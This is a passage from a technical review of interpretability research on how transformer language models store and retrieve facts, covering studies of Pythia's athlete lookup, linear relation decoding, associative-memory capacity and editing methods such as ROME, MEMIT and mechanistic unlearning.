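The right-hand side shows that the head and the output matrix together act as a single direction, Mᵀ u, which scores any hidden state for basketball. Each of the other two sports has its own direction, and the sport with the highest score is the answer. The researchers first subtracted the average hidden state from h. This readout replaced everything the model does at the name from layer 16 onwards, and it was right for 98% of the athletes. Some of the other 2% were athletes for whom the head normally reads an earlier token, perhaps because the model has already identified them by then.

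The same readout works on much earlier hidden states. Its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. Accuracy fell only slightly when the input was only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt mentions sports.

Before the lookup, the model has to combine the parts of the name. Removing the attention outputs of layer 0 or layer 1 ruined the result, but from layer 2 onwards, the researchers could replace every attention output with its average with little effect on the result. The remaining MLP layers turned the combined name into a state from which the sport could be read. With the readout from head 20, this reduced model was right for 85% of the athletes when it stopped at layer 6 and for up to 94% with more layers. The researchers suspect that the later MLP layers mostly strengthen the signal.

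For two-token names, replacing the input to this stack with the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector reduced accuracy only modestly. In this sum, "Jordan" contributes the same vector whoever the person is. A linear readout can recover little about the sport from the sum, but a lot from the state after layer 6. So for this relation, the weights of MLP layers 2 to 6 do most of the conversion from name to attribute, as the storage view holds.

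### The search inside layers 2 to 6

Google DeepMind also tried to find out how these five layers do it. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect whole names. A neuron that computes

max(0, "is Michael" + "is Jordan" − 1)

outputs 1 when both parts are present and 0 otherwise. It could then write everything the model knows about Michael Jordan in one step. This hypothesis makes three predictions, and none of them held.

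Accuracy dropped when the signal passed from one of the five layers to another was replaced with its average, especially for connections that start at layer 2. This is evidence against the first possibility, that the layers work independently of one another's outputs.

The results for Jordan count against the second hypothesis, that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. When the researchers disabled each neuron in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about him, the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

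The third is that a neuron combines the two parts of the name in its own activation function. To test this, the researchers compared four kinds of name:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other first name, Jordan) − (Michael, other surname) + (neither)

Each term is the average activation for names of that kind. The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds up the two parts and 1 for the name detector above. Among the neurons that feed head 20 directly, a median of about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so much of the combining had happened in earlier layers.

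The second hypothesis is that the first few of these layers "hash" each name, giving every full name a vector nearly at right angles to all others, and later layers map these vectors to sports. If so, a readout fitted on some athletes would fail on others throughout the hashing layers and suddenly start to work after them. Its accuracy on other athletes instead rose fairly smoothly, although there was a clear step between layers 4 and 5.

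The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same tokens, which pure hashing would not do. But they did make the representation of a name less like a sum of its parts, so the hashing hypothesis may be partly right. The researchers admit that this weaker version is extremely hard to refute.

One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, has a fairly clear role. Its activation separates a random baseball player from a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly equivalent to the probability of the right answer falling from 85% to 75%. But the neuron also responds to apparently unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links", and the model still gets most baseball players right without it.

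The researchers say they mostly failed to explain the lookup. Their experiments indicate that five layers perform it together, but nobody can identify the neurons that store Jordan's sport. Such neurons may not exist, because in a matrix that stores many pairs as a sum, each weight contributes to many facts.

### Fitted and held-out accuracy

The 98% result does not prove that the sport is in the hidden state. The researchers did not fit the readout to these athletes, but training may have done so, because Pythia's training data probably mentions many of them. Head 20 could in principle contain a separate entry for each athlete, as the later head's map did for each player in network E of the toy examples.

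It would have enough room. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing N points into two groups a linear classifier can produce. For points in d dimensions, with no special alignment among them and a boundary through the origin, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings in total. When N is at most d, the classifier can produce all of them. When N is 2d, it can produce exactly half. For example, with four points in two dimensions the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings. In high dimensions, the share falls quickly beyond that point, so 2d is a reasonable measure of how many arbitrary two-way labels one direction can hold.

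Pythia-2.8B's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, so this capacity is about 5,120 labels. A direction could divide 1,500 athletes perfectly into baseball players and others even if those labels were assigned at random. High accuracy on the athletes used to fit the readout is therefore not evidence of how the model represents sports.

Google DeepMind fitted linear classifiers to predict athletes' sports from 80% of the names and tested them on the other 20%, using ten different splits. By layer 6, the classifiers did well on the held-out athletes, where a classifier fitted to coin-toss labels would be right only half the time. Google DeepMind also reports that swapping the part of the hidden state that the classifiers use changes the model's answer, so later components seem to depend on it.

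This comes close to passing all the checks for storage in the MLP layers, but here too, the embedding of a surname alone can carry some information about the sport, which partly explains the gradual rise from the early layers. The sport is also easy to infer from other facts about an athlete, so the result may not hold for attributes such as year of birth.

### One linear map for a whole relation

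Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked a similar question about many relations. They treated everything between the subject's hidden state s, at a middle layer, and the last hidden state o, at the final position, as one function. They calculated this function's derivative for eight subjects and averaged the results, which gave a matrix W and a constant vector b for each relation:

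o ≈ β W s + b

The factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for W underestimating how strongly o responds to changes in s. They then applied the formula to other subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's own prediction, a measure they call faithfulness.

Their 47 relations covered more than 10,000 pairs, from the instruments musicians play to the past tenses of verbs. They tested only pairs the model got right. The map worked for most subjects in 48% of the relations. The following results are for GPT-J, and the ranges show how they varied with the wording of the prompt.

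| Relation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| A country's capital | 84–87% |
| An athlete's sport | 78–81% |
| A person's occupation | 41–46% |
| A company's chief executive | at most 6% |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, so the last result isn't due to missing facts. The clearest failures were relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

The map also needs an enriched subject. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the method to the subject's embedding instead of a later hidden state, it did much worse. With the later state, the method worked about equally well when the model had read only the subject's name. By inverting W, they also calculated how to change the state for Miles Davis so that GPT-J completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such edits worked best for the relations where the map was most faithful, so the map seems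 to describe something the model uses.

Even if one map, W, gives the right sport for athletes who weren't used to construct it, that doesn't show that each athlete's sport is already in their hidden state. W is calculated from the model's weights, which training has adjusted to all the athletes, including these. The conclusion would follow if W had been fitted only to other athletes' states and answers.

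In Network E, the later head is linear, so the derivative of that step is the head's map, with its entries for all the players, whichever player we calculate it for. A W calculated from eight other players would therefore give David Beckham's sport correctly, although the fact is in the head's weights. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted an ordinary regression to eight subjects. It worked less well, but eight examples are far too few to determine a map between vectors with thousands of entries.

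The failure on chief executives suggests a nonlinear step after the subject's state, such as MLP layers at the final position or several layers that build on each other. It is not evidence that a head stores these facts, because a single linear head that stored them would produce a faithful W. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such relations have too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer.

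### Maps fitted on other subjects

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tests pretrained models by fitting, for each relation, a linear map from the subject's hidden state to the answer's vector in the output matrix. It fits the map on 80% of the subjects and tests it on the rest. The score is the average of 1 divided by the answer's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. At the best layer, the average score over five models was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films.

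The score for people was already 0.44 at the input embeddings, before any layer had run. As with the athletes, much of the success must come from hints in the names. The score then rose gradually and peaked between half and four-fifths of the way through the network.

The paper repeated the test on a public collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, keeping only those the models knew. In three models, the map ranked the right answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. So a map that contains nothing about a particular subject can often recover that subject's attributes. The map still leaves almost half of the known facts unexplained, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence from pretrained models is only correlational.

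In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why some relations are much easier to decode than others. In OLMo-3-7B, a map built like those of Hernandez and colleagues agreed with the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They compared these maps with a readout that contained no information about the relation. To build it, they calculated derivatives for prompts like "Spain is known for" and averaged them over subjects of the same type.

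Across 28 relations, a relation's own map tended to be more faithful when this general readout ranked the model's answers higher (rank correlation 0.74). Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decoding depends largely on what the subject's state already contains, rather than on the relation. A player's sport is among the first things a model generates about them, while a person's father rarely is. OLMo-3-7B's free descriptions of subjects included the sport in 69% of cases and the father in 11%.

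The faithfulness values are probably too high, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects that they then scored. They also scored agreement with the model's answer, whether right or wrong, so the 7.5% for fathers may partly reflect guesses that no map could predict. At the other extreme, when asked for a person's university, the model answered with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people, which is easy to match. The general readout also comes from the model's derivatives, so, like W, it could include facts from later weights.

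### A low rank in the vocabulary

The subject's hidden state may already contain the attribute even when vocabulary projection ranks it low. Geva and colleagues found that the attribute had an average rank of 999.5 in that state before attention raised it to rank 1. Vocabulary projection scores the attribute as u · h, where h is the hidden state and u is the attribute's unembedding vector. An attention head with value-output matrix M scores it as (Mᵀ u) · h. The attribute may be readable along only one of these two directions, u or Mᵀ u.

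Suppose hidden states have three entries, the first of which is 1 for basketball players and −1 for soccer players. The output vectors are (0, 1, 0) for "basketball", (0, −1, 0) for "soccer" and (0, 0, 1) for "Chicago", and Michael Jordan's state is (1, 0, 0.5). Vocabulary projection gives "basketball" a score of 0 and "Chicago" a score of 0.5. An attention head whose map copies the first entry into the second and discards the other entries turns the state into (0, 1, 0), which gives "basketball" a score of 1 and "Chicago" a score of 0.

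The same map gives the right answer for every basketball and soccer player, but it contains no information about any of them. It only converts the encoding of "basketball" in the subject's state into the one the output matrix reads. Hernandez and colleagues found that these encodings differ in practice, since reading the subject's state directly with the output matrix was much less faithful than applying W first.

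When a readout fitted on other subjects works, the storage view is therefore probably right about where the facts are. It is probably wrong only about the last step, where attention translates the attribute instead of copying it.

### How many facts an attention head can hold

There is also direct evidence that attention weights store facts. Geva and colleagues found heads whose weights pair subjects with attributes, and removing the heads that encode capitals stopped Pythia 12B from recalling them. How much of factual recall such heads could account for depends partly on how many subject-attribute pairs one head can store.

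A head's output-value map can store pairs as a sum, just as the storage view says W₂ does. If eᵢ is the vector for subject i and uᵢ the vector for its answer, this linear associative memory is

M = u₁ e₁ᵀ + u₂ e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Error-free lookup needs subject vectors that are exactly at right angles, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that if the vectors are random and only nearly at right angles, the number of subject-attribute pairs a matrix can store grows in proportion to d², its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

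The reason is that errors mostly cancel. When the model looks up subject 1, the right answer scores

u₁ · (M e₁) = 1 + (u₁ · u₂)(e₂ · e₁) + (u₁ · u₃)(e₃ · e₁) + …

The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 1/√d, so each extra term is about 1/d. The terms have random signs, so N of them add up to only about √N/d. In GPT-2 XL, where d is 1,600, 20,000 pairs would produce a typical error of about 0.09. Even the highest of 20,000 wrong answers would usually score around 0.4, well below 1.

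An attention head can't use a full matrix of this kind. In GPT-2 XL, each head's output-value map passes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions. Nichani and colleagues show that this reduces capacity proportionally, here to 4% of the full matrix's capacity, or about 800 pairs per head in the example. This is consistent with the hundreds of pairs that Geva and colleagues found in some heads. With 1,200 heads, the model could store close to a million pairs in its attention weights if it used them for nothing else.

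The theorem assumes that every subject has a different answer. When many subjects share an answer, their errors point in the same direction, and the capacity can fall to about d. This agrees with Cover's result, because a memory for a few sports needs only a few directions, each of which can hold a number of arbitrary labels proportional to d.

The theorem also assumes that every subject has its own random vector. The embedding of "Korea" is roughly such a vector, so an attention head can map it directly to "Seoul". The embeddings of "Michael" and "Jordan" don't add up to one, because other names contain the same tokens, so MLP layers have to separate the names first. This may be why the clearest evidence that attention weights store facts comes from facts about capitals, whose subjects often have short, distinctive names.

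Nichani and colleagues proved that MLP layers have a similar capacity and can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to their number of weights. According to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Dugan and colleagues (2025) constructed MLPs that store K facts with V possible answers using about K log V weights, which matches the theoretical minimum under certain conditions on the answers' vectors.

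### Trading attention weights for MLP weights

Nichani and colleagues then combined both kinds of memory in a small transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP. Each input contained a subject token and a relation token among random distracting tokens, and the model had to give the answer at the end. They assumed that no answer belongs to two relations, so a city, for example, could never also be a sport. They proved that, under this assumption, the model can recall every fact in either of two ways.

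In the first, the attention weights alone store the facts. The output-value maps turn the subject into the sum of all its attributes and the relation into the sum of all its possible answers. Only the right answer appears in both sums, much as in the additive view.

In the second, the attention heads copy the subject and relation vectors to the final position, where the MLP turns their sum into the answer. This resembles network R, in which the subject token only passes on the name.

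Up to logarithmic factors, the number of weights in the chosen component has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Nichani and colleagues trained such models and found that the number of facts they could learn grew in proportion to their total number of weights. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models with small MLPs could learn nearly all of the 1,024 facts if they had more attention weights. Larger MLPs could also make up for having fewer attention weights, as long as attention was large enough to find the relevant tokens.

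In a simplified attention-only version, the model learned the relation's part of the memory first, so for a while during training it would have answered a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country.

Capacity is therefore weak evidence of where a pretrained model stores a given fact. Nichani and colleagues proved that storing N random associations with M equally likely answers takes at least N log₂ M bits. For the 1,500 athletes and three sports, that is about 2,400 bits (300 bytes), which almost any component of Pythia-2.8B could hold.

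Both constructions also leave out the step that the storage and extraction views disagree about. With a single layer, attention reads the subject's embedding before any MLP has changed it, so the model has no enriched subject representation to extract from.

### Facts in the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* changes one assumption by letting training adjust the subjects' vectors instead of keeping them random. Those vectors can then store the facts. For N subjects and R relations, the paper proves that 6R log N + 1 dimensions are enough, with an MLP whose width also grows only with R log N. Each subject's vector contains all of its attributes, as in the paper's version without an MLP, but here the MLP selects among them.

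With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, trained subject vectors needed 128 dimensions for perfect recall, while frozen random ones needed at least 512. The researchers then froze the MLP of a trained model, invented random facts, and calculated subject vectors that encoded them in the format the model had learned. The MLP answered many of the new questions without further training. Its weights therefore contained a general method for selecting attributes, and the facts had to be in the subject vectors. When the same architecture was trained with frozen random subject vectors, the facts had to be in the other weights.

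The embedding of "Jordan" can't hold the attributes of every person with that name, but the hidden state at the end of "Michael Jordan" can hold his. The paper suggests that pretrained models may build such a vector in their intermediate layers. The facts would then be in the weights of the early MLP layers that produce it, and later attention heads or MLP layers would only need to select the relevant attribute. The athlete study found something very similar, although it tested only one relation.

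The paper also proposes that a model's errors might show which of the two kinds of storage it uses. When a model with trained vectors had too few dimensions for all the facts, 78% to 84% of its errors were other attributes of the right subject, as if it had answered "Chicago" when asked for Jordan's sport. In a comparison at similar accuracy, the share was 84% with trained vectors and 39% with frozen ones. The researchers have not yet looked for this pattern in pretrained models.

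Another toy experiment shows that a model can learn a new way to retrieve facts without relearning them. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer on eight attributes of each of 256 subjects. The wording around each fact indicated which kind of attribute would follow. The model learned the facts but failed almost completely on lists of bare pairs, comparable to "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where it had to infer from the examples that the next answer was a country.

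After further training on such lists for half of the subjects, the model could also complete them for the other half. Vasudeva and colleagues think it had learned to infer from the examples which kind of attribute was requested. That skill is shared across subjects, but we can't tell from it where the facts are stored. The inferred relation could select an attribute from the subject's hidden state, or it could activate an attention head that stores the attributes.

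These models are all much simpler than GPT-2 XL or Pythia. They have one or two layers, every subject is a single token, and the facts are random, so an attribute can't be inferred from the subject's name or its other attributes. In ordinary text, some facts appear thousands of times and others once, and a model with dozens of layers could store a common fact in several places. The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may produce different ones. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use such memories, and whether researchers could determine if a particular fact is stored in the attention weights or the MLP.

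## Whether successful editing shows where a fact was stored

If the weights of a middle MLP layer store the Space Needle's city, the right change to those weights should make the model output a different city. Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this. They present it mainly as a tool for studying how GPT-2 XL stores facts, since it changes only one fact at a time.

### How ROME rewrites one association

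ROME treats W₂, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a memory of key-value pairs and changes the value that one subject's key returns. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher would take three steps:

1. Find the key, k_s. Run several short random texts that end in "Space Needle" through the model, record the activity of the layer's neurons at the last subject token, and average it.
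2. Find the new value, v_new. Search by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. Change W₂ so that k_s returns v_new, with the smallest possible total squared error on the pairs already in the memory.

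The third step has an exact solution:

W₂′ = W₂ + (v_new − W₂ k_s) (C⁻¹ k_s)ᵀ / (k_sᵀ C⁻¹ k_s)

The matrix C records how strongly the layer's neurons tend to be active together, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying W₂′ by k_s gives exactly v_new. For any other key k, the output shifts by

(k_sᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k_sᵀ C⁻¹ k_s) × (v_new − W₂ k_s)

Every shift is a multiple of the same vector, which is why the update is called rank-one. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the fraction is the dot product of the two keys. The output for a landmark whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with the Space Needle's key then shifts by a tenth of the difference between the Space Needle's old and new values. In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces the weight of activity patterns that are common in ordinary text, so the update depends mostly on what is distinctive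 about the subject's key.

None of these steps requires knowing where "Seattle" came from. The search for v_new only has to find a vector that the later layers turn into "Paris".

### ROME's results on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset. GPT-2 XL gave the target answer in 22.2% of cases before editing and in 99.8% after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes, reached 99.4% after training on zsRE. ROME also did well on paraphrases, but less well than MEND and another editing network also trained on zsRE. Accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%, although this is a weak test because those facts were so varied that an edit would rarely affect them.

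CounterFact is harder because its new attributes are false and the model initially gives them low probability. It also includes paraphrases and prompts about neighbouring subjects, whose attributes should not change. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, for example, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the intended attribute a higher probability than the alternative in 7,500 test cases.

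| Editing method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Unconstrained fine-tuning often changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects too, and fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems, but its edits also affected the model's output on prompts that weren't about the edited attribute. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond.

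Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the last subject token, and edits around layer 18, close to the peak of the MLP tracing effect, generalised best to paraphrases. Edits to late attention layers mostly made the model repeat the new attribute without generalising. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers have an important role in storing facts, and that their own understanding of where and how the model stores them was accurate. On the project's website, they describe the contrast between the MLP and attention sites as one between parameters for "knowing" and parameters for "saying".

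However, some of this success follows from editing at the last subject token. CounterFact's paraphrases always keep the subject's exact name, so the edited layer receives nearly the same key for each paraphrase and a different key for each neighbour. Any edit that attaches a new output to the subject's name at a point that later layers read should therefore show good generalisation and specificity.

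### Edit success and tracing effects in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues instead tested whether tracing predicts the success of individual edits. If it does, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact traced to layer 6 than for one traced to layer 18.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers five at a time and applied ROME separately at nine layers between 1 and 28. They measured success as

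rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

where P is the probability of the new, false attribute. If an edit raised that probability from 0.02 to 0.95 (invented figures), the score would be 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

The correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, so facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

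The 94.7% mostly reflects the failure of a single layer. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. An edit at the subject in the last layer must fail whenever other words follow the name, because no later attention layer can carry the new value to the final position. The success of edits at layer 25 is more informative, because that layer is far above the MEMIT paper's critical range of layers 3 to 8 and has only three attention layers after it to carry the new value forward.

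Such high scores leave little variation for tracing to predict, which could hide a real relationship. But paraphrase scores varied more, and adding tracing to the layer explained only 2.4 percentage points more of their variance than the layer alone. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting, paraphrases and neighbours, the correlation with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

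They also considered whether facts are so spread out that every edit reaches part of them. But in the 74 of 652 cases where the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2 points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

Writing a new fact may have little to do with where the old one is stored, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks that are closer to causal tracing. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one or five layers. For example, the model should complete the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Spain". The last column shows how much more of the variance in rewrite scores tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, for whichever of the four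 methods had the largest increase.

| Task | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make the answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
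| Fact Forcing | Produce "Spain" even though the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

An edit can lower the probability of "Spain" without changing the weights that originally supplied it, by adding something that cancels "Spain" or favours another country. This may explain the result for Fact Erasure, which is perhaps the most surprising because deleting a fact seems to require finding it.

Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and also aims to recover the right answer. In both, the chosen layer has to supply information that the noise removed, so it makes sense that the results are related. However, tracing helped noticeably only with fine-tuning. It raised the explained variance from 63.4% to 66.6% with five-layer fine-tuning, but by only 0.3 points with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle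 layer.

### Editing the three toy networks

The three imaginary networks from the discussion of restoration effects show why an edit can succeed in a place where the fact was not stored. Suppose we want to make them answer "soccer" instead of "basketball" for Michael Jordan by editing only the MLP at "Jordan". We assume that this MLP's neurons respond differently to different players' names, even in network R, where the MLP's output is normally empty.

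| Network | What turns Jordan into "basketball" | A new MLP output that gives "soccer" |
|---|---|---|
| S (storage) | The MLP at "Jordan" | The vector for soccer |
| E (extraction) | The later head | David Beckham's code |
| R (relay) | The MLP at the final position | Beckham's name minus Jordan's name |

In network E, the later head already turns Beckham's code into "soccer", so the edit only has to give Jordan the same code. In network R, adding the difference between the names turns "Jordan" into "Beckham" in the hidden state. The later head then copies the new name, and the MLP at the final position looks up Beckham's sport. In both networks, the edit leaves the weights that link Jordan to basketball unchanged.

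ROME's search for v_new could find any of these outputs, since any vector that makes the later layers produce the new answer will do. The edit would apply only to Jordan's key, so the networks' answers about the other players wouldn't change. The three networks would therefore look the same on the measures that Meng and colleagues used to argue for storage. A successful edit shows that later layers use what the edited layer writes, which makes the subject's hidden state a carrier, but it doesn't show that the old attribute came from the edited weights.

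Side effects could be more revealing. If Jordan received Beckham's code, the model might also describe him as English. Meng and colleagues call this kind of change essence drift. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, as if the edit had made it more like a typical Microsoft product instead of changing only its developer. But the penalty in step 2 is meant to suppress such changes, so their absence wouldn't rule out network E.

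The missing correlation is also weak evidence against the storage view. If any middle MLP layer can hold any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, edits should work at every middle layer, whichever one held the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They point out that this would be surprising, because other research had found that swapping a transformer's layers does serious damage. Edits also succeeded at layers 1 and 25, which the conjecture doesn't cover because it concerned only the middle layers.

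Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the model's activations carry factual information, while editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But their results undermine using tracing to choose a layer to edit, and using successful edits to confirm what a trace seems to show.

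### Optimal edits to random attention heads

An edit could still be evidence if it worked much better at the proposed location than elsewhere. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where this seemed to be true. Earlier work had used probes to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the language model Alpaca-7B, that appeared to represent truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful.

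When Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit to 16 randomly chosen heads, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. They repeated this with 16 random sets, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. By the usual standard, this was strong evidence that the original 16 heads were special.

But the method had calculated the fixed vectors from the same activations as the probes, so it may have produced poor edits for other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They used pairs of true and false answers to train a rank-one change to the chosen heads' attention weights. With these edits, random heads were often as effective as the original 16. Both came close to the result of training the heads in every layer.

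Wang and Veitch then edited one head at a time. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone matched training across the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Since several unrelated places work equally well, success at one can't show that truthfulness is located there. They conclude that such edits provide little or no evidence of localization.

Truthfulness is a general tendency that affects almost every answer, so it may be easier to control from many places than a single fact, such as which city a landmark is in. The experiment also didn't involve MLP layers. But ROME also searches for an effective output and inserts it with a rank-one update, so comparing edits at two layers still partly measures how well the editing method suits each layer.

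### Unlearning in the fact-lookup layers

The quality of an edit might be better evidence. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only selected components. They compared components chosen by causal tracing with "fact-lookup" MLP layers, modelled on those Google DeepMind identified in its athlete study. To find these layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and chose the range where accuracy rose quickly, which was layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

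One task was to train the models to forget the sport of every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the old answer, both in the original format and in a four-option multiple-choice question, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Components trained | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
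| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the tracing-based components made the model much less likely to answer "basketball" in the original format, but it could still pick "basketball" from a list. Training the fact-lookup layers prevented the model from doing either. The advantage over training the whole model was much smaller, though, so much of the gap between the fact-lookup layers and the tracing-based components is due to how badly the latter did.

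Guo and colleagues also edited models to assign a new, false sport to 16 or 64 individual athletes. All the main approaches did about equally well in the original format, but in multiple-choice questions the fact-lookup edits produced the new sport more often than the alternatives, by a margin of more than 40%. The fact-lookup edits also did best on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact facts, where the alternatives included editing randomly chosen MLP layers.

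A second test measured whether the old facts were still recoverable. The researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. If an edit had only blocked a shared route from athletes to sports, repairing the route for some athletes should restore it for the rest. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after tracing-based edits, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. But editing the whole model, all MLP layers or a random selection of components gave results competitive with editing the fact-lookup layers, so the result isn't specific to those layers.

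Guo and colleagues also trained probes on athletes whose sports they hadn't edited, then applied the probes to the edited models. After tracing-based edits, the early layers still represented the old sport almost perfectly. This is partly unavoidable because changing a late layer cannot affect the hidden states in earlier layers, and in Gemma-7B tracing had mainly selected late MLP layers.

That choice also limits what the comparison can show about the storage view, because late layers are not part of Meng and colleagues' early site. The fact-lookup layers are closer to that site in function, so the success of edits there fits the storage view fairly well. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing-based edits fail because they target extraction instead of lookup. Their evidence is less clear on CounterFact. When they trained a mask that set selected weights to zero, the tracing-based version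 removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 0.13% of those in the fact-lookup layers.

The multiple-choice results support a practical form of localization. Finding the layers where an attribute becomes readable can help researchers make edits that still work when the question's format changes. This is a stronger result than success on the original prompt, and editing random MLP layers didn't match it. But an edit can work in a new format because it is made before the routes to the answer divide, even if the original fact is stored later in the network. In network E, giving Jordan another player's code would change the network's answer about his sport in every format that relies on the later head. Retraining on other athletes might not restore the old answer, even though the head would still link Jordan's original code to basketball.

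## Whether the pattern holds across models and kinds of prompt

Most of the experiments behind the storage and extraction views used GPT-2 XL, GPT-J or a Pythia model, with English prompts that the model completed correctly. Other models may divide recall differently between the last subject token and later attention, and a model can complete a prompt correctly without recalling a fact.

### Early attention in Qwen-based models

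The broadest comparison is the replication by Choe and colleagues, which covers 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. They include GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models, and DeepSeek models made by further training LLaMA or Qwen models. The researchers traced 100 correctly completed CounterFact prompts.

Restoration at the last subject token pointed to early MLP layers in the GPT and LLaMA models, and also to early attention layers in the Qwen-based ones. To compare MLP and attention layers, the researchers found where each type's effect was most concentrated and froze those layers' outputs at the corrupted values. The table shows how much of the restoration effect this removed.

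| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

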